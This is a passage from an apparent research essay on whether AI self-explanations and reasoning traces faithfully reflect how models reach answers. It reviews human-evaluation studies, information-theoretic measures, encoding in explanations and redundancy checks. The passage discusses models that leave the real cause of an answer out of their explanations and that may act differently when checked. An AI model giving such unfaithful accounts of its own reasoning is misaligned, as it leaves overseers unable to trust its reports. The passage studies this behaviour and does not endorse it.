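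Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions based on these results. In each question, participants had to pick which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. They also saw what the model wrote after the deletion. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Education and experience with AI made no consistent difference. Even when at least half the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

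For a choice among four options, 29% correct corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.15, the same as for the reader of the loan letters. The loan figures are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but the 29% result shows that a $d'$ this low is realistic for some tasks.

In one problem, about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters". The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although most people would probably expect the source to be another of the options, an earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint.

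This example also suggests a limit to the test. The length of the sprint is in the question, so the model can still find it after someone deletes the sentence that repeats it, but deleting the filler phrase changes how the trace continues. Some of the influences that people missed may therefore have affected the trace's phrasing and had little to do with why the model gave its answer. Levy and colleagues describe the ability they tested as a necessary condition for understanding the model's process from its text. Their participants never had to judge whether a trace was faithful, so the result doesn't measure how often people detect distortion.

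### Do traces help people judge answers?

There is more research on whether reasoning text helps people catch mistakes. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning to 50 people recruited in university classes. The problems covered arithmetic, general knowledge and logic, and GPT-5 had solved all of them correctly in every format. The researchers then inserted a single error, such as a miscalculation or a false premise, into some of the reasoning traces. Participants had to say whether each trace contained an error and, if so, where.

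| Format | False alarms on correct traces | Located the inserted error | Would rely on it (1–5) | Easy to understand (1–5) | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 | 3.66 | 6% |
| Plain chain of thought | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 | 4.12 | 22% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 | 3.61 | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 | 3.62 | 26% |
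| Series of subproblems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 | 3.28 | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 | 3.08 | 14% |

Someone who locates an error has also detected it, so the hit rates are at least as high as the location rates. This means $d'$ is at least 3.1 for the plain chain of thought and about 1.0 for the template, both far above 0.15. People can be good at finding errors that appear in a short trace.

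The ranking of the formats is less certain. Each format received at most 50 judgements, divided between correct and altered traces. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to 2 mistakes in 26 and 5 in 24, so the gap could easily be chance. The formats also didn't contain the same errors, because Lim and colleagues altered general-knowledge traces only in the subproblem and template formats. Still, their finding that participants' preferences didn't match their performance is plausible. Participants liked the plan-and-solution format best, but located only 57% of the errors in it.

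*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the answer stays the same and only the reasoning is wrong. Its 68 participants each checked six factual claims. In one example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California and then on the Atlantic. Some of the reasoning also ended with a sentence expressing certainty or doubt.

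| | Accepted the answer | Confidence in decision (1–7) | Trust in the information (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 94% | 5.77 | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 5.47 | 3.81 |
| Expression of certainty | 96% | 5.96 | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 5.59 | 3.97 |
| Expression of doubt | 84% | 5.31 | 3.75 |

Participants reacted to the flaws, but most of them still accepted the answer. They may have noticed the flaws and accepted it anyway, since someone could spot the mistake about California and still know that Miami is in Florida. Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning seemed correct and consistent, but they don't report the responses, which would have shown whether participants noticed. They do report that a single sentence about certainty affected acceptance at least as much as the quality of the reasoning did.

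Several participants said they used the reasoning to audit the model. One wrote, "It shows me if the answer it provided is hiding any context." A contradiction about Miami can help them do this, but they can't tell from the text alone when the reasoning leaves out a postcode.

The largest of these experiments had the least encouraging results. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions, then gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the American law school entrance test, with an AI assistant to help. The assistant was right on five of the ten problems in every condition.

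| | Answer only | Summary of reasoning with answer | Full trace before answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Assistant | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Confidence in own answers (0–100) | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Trust in the assistant (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Chance that a right answer got more confidence than a wrong one | 59% | 59% | 56% |

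A comparison of the two groups that used GPT-5 shows that the summary increased trust but didn't improve scores or help people tell which of their own answers were right. In the last row of the table, 50% would mean that their confidence carried no information. People who saw reasoning rated their confidence in the assistant's answers at about 77 out of 100 on average, although half of those answers were wrong.

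The group that saw the full trace had lower scores, but the trace may not have been the cause. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model for that group, and they also hid its answer behind a button. They matched the two models on whether their answers were right, but not on how clearly the models explained those answers.

### From wrong answers to false accounts

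None of these three experiments tested faithfulness. Fernandes and colleagues explicitly set aside whether the traces reflected the model's computation, and Lim and colleagues say they don't treat traces as records of it. The results do apply to distortions that also leave a mistake in the text, but the high scores don't apply to fluent omissions, which contain no mistake to locate. In those cases the reader can judge only whether the explanation is plausible, and Chen and colleagues found plausibility to be a poor guide to how a model answers related questions.

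The results on trust are indirectly relevant to distortion. A confident sentence made people accept more answers whatever the quality of the reasoning, and a summary made them trust the assistant more without making them better judges. Both seem to have moved the threshold without adding much sensitivity ($d'$). If people treat explanations as they treat answers, fluent and confident reasoning will lead them to flag fewer explanations, both faithful and distorted, so they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more distortion. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (2019), Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert found that a system's accuracy mattered more for users' trust than how truthfully its explanations represented it. People may therefore trust a model's false accounts of its reasoning because its answers are usually right.

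Wrong answers can also make readers seem better at detecting distortion than they are. Among the chains that Shen and colleagues labelled, the experts judged 204 of the 393 with wrong answers to be unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of the 790 with right answers (23%). Someone who flagged every wrong answer without reading the reasoning would have a hit rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 24%. This gives a $d'$ of about 0.77, a moderate score that would reflect only the ability to check answers.

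*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that automated detectors have this problem. When methods scored a chain by measuring the model's behaviour, the scores mostly tracked whether the answer was correct. A language model acting as a judge was the strongest method tested, but it performed worse when the models' answers were wrong. The paper recommends evaluating detectors separately on right and wrong answers, and experiments with people need the same precaution.

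There appears to be no published experiment in which people read self-explanations from current models, some with a known hidden cause, and say which ones are distorted. Hint tests could supply the explanations. If the hints pointed to the right option, every answer would be correct, so readers couldn't identify the distorted explanations by checking the answers. Researchers would need about 2,500 independent judgements, half of them on distorted explanations, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the reader of the loan letters from someone who guesses, at the usual 5% significance level.

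## Explanation as a communication channel

Someone on a bad telephone line, much like an applicant with a single letter, has only the words that arrived, and some of those words may be wrong. Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of this problem in 1948, and several groups of researchers have applied it to explanations.

In Shannon's model, a *source* produces a message, an *encoder* turns it into a signal, and a *channel* carries the signal to a *decoder*, which reconstructs the message from it. *Noise* alters the signal on the way. For the loan program, the message is the real reason for the refusal, the encoder is the software that writes the letter, and the decoder is the applicant. A letter that gives short employment as the reason when the program used only the postcode counts as a corrupted message. The post delivers that letter intact, so the noise must enter while the software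 writes it.

### Measuring what a reader learns

Shannon measured uncertainty by *entropy*. If $U$ can take several values and $p(u)$ is the probability of each, its entropy in bits is

$$H(U) = -\sum_u p(u)\log_2 p(u)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has only about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right.

*Mutual information* is the average drop in the entropy of one thing when someone learns another:

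$$I(U;E) = H(U) - H(U \mid E)$$

Here $H(U \mid E)$ is the average entropy that remains in $U$ after someone reads $E$. Mutual information is 0 if $E$ has no statistical connection with $U$, and it can't exceed $H(U)$.

Suppose a model uses a certain factor, such as a postcode, in half of its decisions. Its explanations name the factor in 25% of the cases where the model used it, which is the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned cues in Anthropic's hint test, and they never name it otherwise. Let $U$ be whether the model used the factor and $E$ whether the explanation names it. Then 1,000 decisions look like this:

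| | Factor named | Factor not named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used it | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| Model did not use it | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Before reading, the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty. An explanation that names the factor removes all of it. After one that doesn't, the probability that the model used the factor is 375 out of 875, or 43%, which leaves 0.985 bits. So

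$$I(U;E) = 1 - (0.125 \times 0 + 0.875 \times 0.985) \approx 0.14$$

The explanation carries about 0.14 bits of information out of a possible 1 bit. Over 90% of that information comes from the one explanation in eight that names the factor. When an explanation doesn't name the factor, the reader's probability that the factor was used falls only from 50% to 43%.

The same calculation for other disclosure rates gives:

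| Share of uses that explanations disclose | Information (bits) | Probability of use after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.14 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 33% |
| 75% | 0.55 | 20% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 9% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% |

Fabrication also makes explanations less informative. If the explanations with the 25% rate named the factor in 5% of the cases where the model hadn't used it, the information would fall from 0.14 bits to 0.06, because a mention would no longer guarantee that the model had used the factor.

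A reader can reach 43% only if they know the disclosure rate. Someone who expects an explanation to name every important factor will lower their estimate from 50% to 0%, and will be wrong in 375 of the 875 silent cases.

Shen and colleagues calculated the mutual information between whether an answer was correct and whether their experts judged its chain of thought faithful, and found only a weak association. By their counts, learning whether an answer is correct provides about 0.06 of a possible 0.91 bits of information about the experts' judgment. Liu and colleagues, who built $D_1$ and $D_2$ from mutual information between the steps of a chain, also found that unfaithfulness had a weak or inconsistent relationship with correctness.

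The *data processing inequality* limits what later steps can add. If $B$ depends on $A$, and $C$ depends on $A$ only through $B$, then

$$I(A;C) \le I(A;B)$$

Suppose a company shows users a summary of each explanation in the example, and the summarizer leaves out half the mentions at random. The information falls to about 0.07 bits, and rewording the summary can't restore what was lost. The inequality holds only if the summarizer learns about the decision from the explanation alone. Someone who can query the model again has another source of information, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

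### Recovering the answer from the explanation

Most applications of the model take the message to be the answer, which is much easier to check than the process behind it. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, split the work between a classifier, an explainer and a "layperson". The classifier might decide whether a film review is positive. The explainer sees the review and the decision, and passes on a few words from the review in no particular order. The layperson sees only those words and guesses the decision. Over $N$ reviews, the *communication success rate* is

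$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[\,C(x_n) = L(E(x_n, C(x_n)))\,\big]$$

where $C$, $E$ and $L$ are the classifier, explainer and layperson, and the bracket is 1 when the guess matches the decision and 0 otherwise. The layperson was a simple statistical model in most of the experiments and a human in others. Treviso and Martins kept the model simple because a more powerful one might guess well even from a bad explanation. They found that words chosen by attention, the weight a network gives to each word as it reads, communicated the decision better than words chosen by two rival methods.

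The set-up comes from the philosopher David Lewis's signalling games, in which a sender and a receiver both gain by settling on a code, and any code works. This becomes a problem when the explainer and the layperson are two programs that learn together. They could settle on "the" for positive and "of" for negative, and communicate the decision perfectly without explaining it. To prevent this "trivial protocol", Treviso and Martins banned very common words and hid the decision from the explainer most of the time. By the end of training, the explainer saw the decision with a probability of 20%.

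They used the success rate as a criterion of plausibility. It suits plausibility better than faithfulness, because a layperson can recover a decision from words that played no part in it. The measure would also be of little use for ordinary self-explanations, because a letter that begins "We have refused your application" conveys the decision whatever reason follows.

*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) describes two channels that end in the same explanation $E$, one starting from the input $X$ and the other from the answer $Y$. The paper calls $I(X;E)$ the *relevance* of the explanation and $I(Y;E)$ its *informativeness*.

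They tested both scores on pairs of sentences with a label for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The explanations were either words that people had marked as important or sentences by ChatGPT. Since nobody can calculate the mutual information of texts exactly, Zhu and Rudzicz used software to turn each text into a list of numbers and then estimated the scores. For relevance, they trained a program to match each input with its own explanation in a batch of $N$, and used

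$$\hat{I}(X;E) = \ln N - \mathcal{L}_N$$

where $\mathcal{L}_N$ is the program's average error on the matching task. This gives a lower bound that can't exceed $\ln N$. For informativeness, they measured how much better a program predicted the label from the explanation than from random numbers.

Relevance largely reflected shared vocabulary and similar meaning. For the ChatGPT explanations, such overlap accounted for 57% to 60% of the variation in relevance with two of the three text-to-number programs. Another language model's ratings of reasoning quality accounted for only 16% to 21% of the variation in informativeness. Relevance and informativeness also traded off slightly in the ChatGPT explanations, with a correlation of about −0.06 in the only case where Zhu and Rudzicz give a figure.

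The estimates depend heavily on the software. The relevance of the ChatGPT explanations was 2.88 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) with OpenAI's program and 0.00 with RoBERTa, an older model. Their informativeness was −0.002 nats with OpenAI's program and 0.03 with RoBERTa, while the maximum for three equally common labels is 1.10. True mutual information can't be negative, and a person could probably infer the label from many of these explanations, because ChatGPT had the label in its instructions. The low figures therefore probably reflect weak estimation more than a lack of information in the explanations.

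ChatGPT was also explaining a label that Zhu and Rudzicz had given it rather than its own answer. Both scores would be the same whatever process had produced the label.

### Limits on short explanations and on few queries

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation $g$ as a simpler program that imitates the whole model $f$. Rao measures the length of each by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K(g)$ for the explanation, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the same function. Rao proves that if $g$ is shorter than $f$ by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the short program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $f$ could not have needed a longer program.

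The theorem assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. It guarantees only one disagreement, which could be one in a billion inputs. Rao's accompanying error bound covers the worst case, and for a model that answers yes or no, it amounts to a single wrong answer.

Rao also derives a trade-off between length and error for models whose output changes gradually with their input. If the output changes at most $L$ times as fast as the input, and the input has $d$ features, an explanation with error $\delta$ needs no more than about

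$$\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

bits, up to a constant factor. With ten features, halving the error multiplies this allowance by more than 1,000. But it's an upper limit, and many models need far less. Rao gives a matching lower limit for every such model, which can't be right, because a model that always outputs 5 meets the assumption and has a very short explanation with no error at all.

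Another of the theorems is also too strong. It concerns random yes/no functions of $n$ binary inputs, for which a complete table of answers takes $2^n$ bits. Rao claims that almost any explanation even slightly shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. But an explanation that listed three quarters of the answers and gave "no" for the rest would be wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs. Rao's argument works for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.

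The theorem about a single disagreement doesn't depend on these results, but it has little bearing on self-explanations because Rao defines a model purely by its outputs. A program that adds by carrying digits and one that looks up sums are therefore the same model and have the same explanation. Rao also argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. But American credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for one refusal rather than a short imitation of their whole model, and Rao shows that an explanation that only has to be accurate near one input never needs to be longer than one that must be accurate everywhere.

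Even when a short and accurate explanation exists, a tester may not be able to find it. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) analyses LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used programs that hide random features of an input, record how the output changes, and estimate which features matter. In the paper's version of the channel, the message is the set of $k$ influential features out of $d$. The tester's choice of what to hide is the channel's input, and the model's response is its output.

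If $k$ of $d$ features matter, the uncertainty about which ones is $H(S) = \log_2\binom{d}{k}$. For example, if two of the twelve fields on a loan application matter, there are 66 possible pairs, or about 6.04 bits of uncertainty. Each yes/no decision provides at most 1 bit, so six resubmissions can't reliably identify the pair.

For $T$ queries, the rate is $R = H(S)/T$, and the *capacity* $C$ is the most information one query can provide about the explanation under any way of choosing what to hide. Karakaya and Ercetin state two theorems. If $R$ is greater than $C$, the probability of naming the wrong set of features approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, whatever method the tester uses. If $R$ is less than $C$, a tester who checks every possible set will almost certainly find the right one.

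The impossibility theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible explanations, all equally likely, and that queries don't affect one another. It treats a set with one wrong feature as a complete failure, and it holds $R$ fixed, so the number of possible explanations has to grow with the number of queries. The positive theorem also assumes that the features' effects add up and that the noise is normally distributed.

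In a simulation with twelve features, two of them influential, checking every set succeeded with close to the predicted number of queries, while methods resembling LIME and KernelSHAP needed more. Karakaya and Ercetin also hid parts of a photograph of an astronaut from a program that responded only to the face. With 300 queries, they could locate the face when they divided the picture into a few large pieces, but the results got worse as the number of pieces approached 300.

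These limits apply to auditors who test a model by changing its input. That channel contains no text the model wrote about itself, so the limits don't apply to self-explanations.

### Informative explanations that mislead

Mutual information depends on how well one variable predicts another, not on what words mean. Suppose that whenever an applicant's postcode decided the case, the lender's letter says it played no part, and whenever it played no part, the letter says it was decisive. If each happens half the time, the letters carry one bit about whether the postcode decided the case, the maximum possible, even though every applicant who believes them will be wrong.

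*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) studies a less obvious version, in explanations that consist of selected parts of the input. For example, a program might explain a diagnosis by showing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is more likely. Neither height nor hair colour is a sign of pneumonia, but anyone who notices the pattern can infer the diagnosis from which of the two is shown, as accurately as from the full record.

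Puli and colleagues call this *encoding*. Let $x_v$ be the values of a set of inputs $v$, let $E_v$ be whether the explanation selected exactly that set, and let $y$ be the answer. An explanation encodes if, with some probability above zero, it shows values $a$ for which

$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

This means that even someone who knows the values can predict the answer better by also knowing that the explanation selected them.

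In one example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coin flips. The answer matches $a$ 90% of the time if $c$ is 1, and matches $b$ 90% of the time if $c$ is 0. The explanation shows $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0, but never shows $c$ itself. Someone who goes only by the value shown can predict the answer 70% of the time, while someone who knows that the choice depends on $c$ can predict it 90% of the time, because they can work out $c$ from whether $a$ or $b$ appears.

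A scoring method *weakly detects* encoding if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. It *strongly detects* encoding if every explanation that doesn't encode scores higher than every one that does. The weak guarantee helps little with short explanations, which may be unable to reach the best score. Puli and colleagues prove that two methods, ROAR and FRESH, fail even at weak detection. Both reward an explanation for leaving nothing useful among the inputs it didn't select, and both give the coin-flip explanation a perfect score. A third method, EVAL-X, rewards explanations whose values predict the answer. It detects encoding weakly but not strongly, and it ranks the coin-flip explanation above one that always shows $c$.

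Their own method subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v; y \mid x_v = a)\big]$$

The proof of strong detection assumes that the weight $\alpha$ is large enough. How large depends on the explanations being compared, because slight encoding needs a large weight for its penalty to outweigh a good EVAL-X score. The experiments used a weight of 20.

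Puli and colleagues then tested Meta's language model Llama 3 on reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either confirmed this description or indicated that the adjectives should be swapped. They asked the model for the reviewer's opinion of the film and for all the words it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied. These explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below −0.69, the threshold for encoding in this task. A reader can infer the model's answer from "hollow" but will wrongly conclude that the second sentence made no difference.

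An explanation can also avoid encoding and still be false. An explanation that always shows the same part of the input never encodes, because the choice of part reveals nothing. A lender that cited length of employment to every applicant would pass the test, even if it decided by postcode. Puli and colleagues also leave explanations in free prose to future work.

Something like encoding can happen in a chain of thought. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require information to pass from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, and set three conditions for a faithful chain. It is *sufficient* if $H(A \mid C)$ is low, so that a reader can predict the answer from the chain. It is *complete* if $I(P;A \mid C)$ is close to 0, so that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer beyond what is in the chain. It is *necessary* if changing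 the chain changes the answer. They stress that sufficiency doesn't show that the model relied on the chain, and that reading transcripts isn't enough to establish necessity.

The harsh paragraph about the loan applicant's employment could meet all three conditions, because the postcode affects the decision only through the paragraph's tone. An applicant won't recognise that influence, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee that a reader gets a true account.

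Jia and colleagues compared their faithfulness measures with how often two open models disclosed the influence of hints. When a hint had changed its answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%. The sufficiency measure and the measures based on the answer's sensitivity to each part of the text also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. One necessity measure, which compared the model's answers with and without access to the chain of thought, ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B as more faithful. This is weak support for the measures that agreed with the disclosure rates, because with only two models a random ranking would have a 50% chance of agreeing.

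### Which premises hold for a self-explanation

Shannon's theory assumes that a definite message exists before anyone sends it, and that it comes from a known range of possibilities. A hint test meets these conditions because it checks only whether the cue changed the answer. The broader question of why the model gave an answer doesn't meet them, because people can describe the computation at several levels of detail, and nobody has a list of all the possible reasons with their probabilities. Without such a list, the entropy of "the reason" is undefined. Karakaya and Ercetin avoid this problem by defining the message as a set of exactly $k$ features.

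As the sender, the model must also have access to the information it is supposed to convey. A model that explains an earlier answer can recompute its activations from the text, but it can't recover what the text leaves out. Suppose a model chose at random between two lines of reasoning that led to the same answer, and the product then discarded the chain of thought. By the data processing inequality, an explanation written from the question and answer alone carries no information about which line the model took. When the information is available, the explanation could draw on it, but finding out whether it does requires evidence from inside the model.

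The premise that noise is independent of the message fails more clearly. Static on a telephone line is as likely to drown out "postcode" as "employment", but errors in self-explanations depend on what is being explained. In Young's hint tests, for example, disclosure varied greatly with the type of cue.

Shannon's mathematics can handle noise that depends on the message, as in the 0.14-bit example, where only one of the two messages ever gets lost. But the calculation needs the probability of each error, and those probabilities have to stay the same between uses. They may not if a model behaves differently when someone is checking it. Errors that depend on the message also make the simplest remedy, asking again, less useful, because a second explanation may repeat the first one's mistake.

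Karakaya and Ercetin simulated a similar difference between random and systematic error. When the only disturbance was random noise, reducing it brought the error rate close to zero. They then removed the random noise and let the features interact in ways their methods couldn't represent. The error rate levelled off above zero, even when the interactions were fairly weak.

The premise of a shared code holds only for the meaning of the words. The model and the reader both use English, so "I compared your income with the size of the loan" has a settled meaning. Engineers design an encoder and decoder together so that each signal stands for a particular message, but nobody has set up such a correspondence between a model's sentences and its activations. Readers interpret the sentence as they would if a loan officer had written it, whether or not the model made the comparison. Treviso and Martins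 had to prevent the opposite problem, trivial protocols that work as a code between two programs but mean nothing to a person.

Finally, many communication systems give the receiver a rule for recognising an invalid message. For example, a sender can add one extra digit to a string of 0s and 1s so that the number of 1s is always even. If noise flips a single digit, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the receiver knows that something went wrong, though not what the original was. The rule works because half of all possible strings are invalid. Readers of explanations have a few such rules, such as checking for contradictions, but a letter in which an error has replaced "your postcode" with "your short employment" still reads as a valid letter.

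## Whether redundancy exposes distortion

A *parity bit* is an extra binary digit that keeps the number of 1s in a message even. It reveals one flipped digit but not two, because a second flip makes the count even again. If a message has three digits and a parity bit, and each of the four has an independent 1% chance of flipping, about 3.9% of messages arrive damaged, and the parity check misses about one in 67 of those. The check would never detect a fault that always flipped digits in pairs.

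The check also depends on the sender working out the parity bit from the correct message, before any noise. If the sender means to write 101 but writes 111 and works out the parity bit from that, the message is 1111, which passes the check.

The same is true of self-explanations, because the error enters while the model is writing. Any support the model adds comes after the error and tends to agree with it. The loan program's letter could go on to describe how often people in new jobs miss payments. That paragraph would overlap with the stated reason and be consistent with it, but the applicant would still not learn about the postcode.

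Extra material can expose a distortion in an explanation only if the material depends on something other than the explanation. A log of which rule the program used would work, and so would the result of a second application from a different postcode. Both depend on what the program does, so a letter that gives a false explanation is likely to conflict with them.

### The cost of a shared error

Suppose 20% of a model's explanations are distorted, and someone asks for three explanations of every decision. If the distortions are random and independent, all three explanations are distorted in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. Under that assumption, asking again seems like an easy and powerful check.

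But now suppose 16 of those 20 percentage points come from a *shared error*, a distortion that appears in every version because all the versions have the same cause. Training might have taught the model never to mention postcodes, for example. Let $s$ be the share of decisions with a shared error, and let $q$ be the chance that any one explanation of the remaining decisions is distorted. The share of decisions for which all $k$ explanations are distorted is then

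$$s + (1-s)\,q^k$$

With $s = 0.16$, $q$ has to be about 0.048 for a single explanation to be distorted 20% of the time.

| Explanations requested | All distorted if errors are independent | All distorted if 16 points are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 16.0% |
| 10 | Under 0.001% | 16.0% |

The shared error also makes agreement almost useless as evidence against distortion. Suppose each decision has one true reason and one tempting false one, so that distorted explanations always match. With independent errors, the three explanations agree on 520 of 1,000 decisions and are false for 8 of those, so agreement lowers the probability of distortion from 20% to 1.5%. With the shared error, they agree on 886 decisions and are false for 160 of those, so agreement lowers the probability only to 18%.

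Disagreement between explanations is useful with or without the shared error, because at least one of them must be false. But with the shared error, they disagree on only 114 decisions instead of 480. Disagreement also doesn't show which explanation is wrong.

No published work appears to estimate how much of the distortion in real self-explanations is shared. Zaman and Srivastava's repeated sampling suggests that the amount depends on which cue influenced the answer. When the cue was metadata or black squares, sampling more chains of thought from the smaller models barely helped, as we would expect if the chains shared an error.

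### Asking again

Most experiments on extra material test whether it helps people catch wrong answers. Wrong answers are easier to expose than false accounts of reasoning because people can check them against facts that don't depend on the model, such as the population of Brazil. For a claim about what a model computed, the only comparable evidence outside the model is its behaviour. The experiments therefore give an optimistic picture of how well the same material would expose distortion, though they do show how people react to the material.

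People seem to treat repetition as confirmation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. The participants then retried the questions using follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

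The study was small, and Kim and colleagues offer these numbers only as context. Becoming more confident is reasonable if the errors are independent, but the participants couldn't know whether they were.

Visible disagreement seems more helpful. In *One vs. Many* (FAccT 2024), Lee and colleagues gave 252 people one or more passages that a language model had written in answer to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, people thought the system was less capable but understood the information better. This benefit was greater with two passages than with three.

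An applicant who received two letters about the same refusal, one citing employment and the other income, would have a similar reason for caution. Both letters might still be true but incomplete, since a decision can have more than one cause. If both cited employment because the program's designers had written only one template, the applicant would have no warning.

### A second model and a second side

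A different model has had different training, so it should share fewer of the first model's errors. That makes it useful for checking an answer, but it's much less clear how it can help check an account of the first model's reasoning. It sees only what the first model wrote, so it can only guess at a likely process. Two models can also reach the same answer for different reasons, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when they predicted that a saleswoman would leave her job. Conflicting explanations may therefore both be faithful, while matching ones may only reflect conventional reasons that both models learned from human writing.

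Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of added text. They wanted participants who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited people who had finished secondary school and used problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

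Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw R1's reasoning trace, and a third saw the answers with a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini. The other two groups saw the answers with text written by another model, DeepSeek V3. One of them got an argument that the answer was correct, and the other got reasons for and against it. The table adds $d'$, which measures how well people distinguished right answers from wrong ones and is calculated from the acceptance rates.

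| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly | $d'$ | Said it helped them understand how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.2 | Not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.6 | 56.5% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.4 | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.4 | 83.0% |
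| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.5 | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided text improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't really support "only", because the summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the full trace did as well as the two-sided text on both overall measures. The clearer difference is in how readily people accepted answers, which was 57% of the time after reading both sides and about 65% after reading the trace. This lower acceptance rate makes the two-sided text attractive where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, but it isn't evidence of better judgement.

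Even the overall improvement is uncertain. The largest improvement over the bare answer was 6.6 percentage points, but each group made only about 200 judgements, so a difference of up to 10 points in the share judged correctly could easily be chance.

Of these results, the last column is the most relevant to the problem of false accounts, because the question was about how the AI had reached its answer. The most popular text was the one-sided argument, which V3 had written after being told to explain why the answer was correct, without seeing R1's reasoning. R1's own trace came last. People may have been rating clarity, and R1's trace isn't necessarily faithful either. But if a text from an unrelated process can make most readers feel they understand the original process, then adding such a text to a self-explanation is more likely to reassure them than to expose a distortion.

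The two-sided text has a different weakness. In one example, R1 correctly evaluated an integral, but V3 still had to give reasons why the answer might be wrong. It listed possible mistakes, such as misapplying a symmetry rule or forgetting a factor of one half, though R1 had made none of them. A parity check is informative because its result depends on whether there is an error. An argument for the opposite answer appears every time, so its presence isn't evidence of an error, and readers have to judge how strong it is.

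Si and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea in 2023, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. In what they called *contrastive explanation*, people checking a factual claim saw a model's case for the claim and its case against it. This made people less likely to go along with the model when it was wrong, but it didn't do significantly better than giving them search results. Kim and colleagues point out that the study had only 16 participants in each condition.

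The equivalent for a self-explanation would be to ask a model to argue that the explanation leaves out the real cause. For the loan letter, the model might suggest that the postcode was decisive. That would be a valuable lead for an auditor who can resubmit the application with another postcode. The applicant would be no better off than with the letter alone, because they would have two plausible explanations and no way to choose between them.

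### Cited sources and visible contradictions

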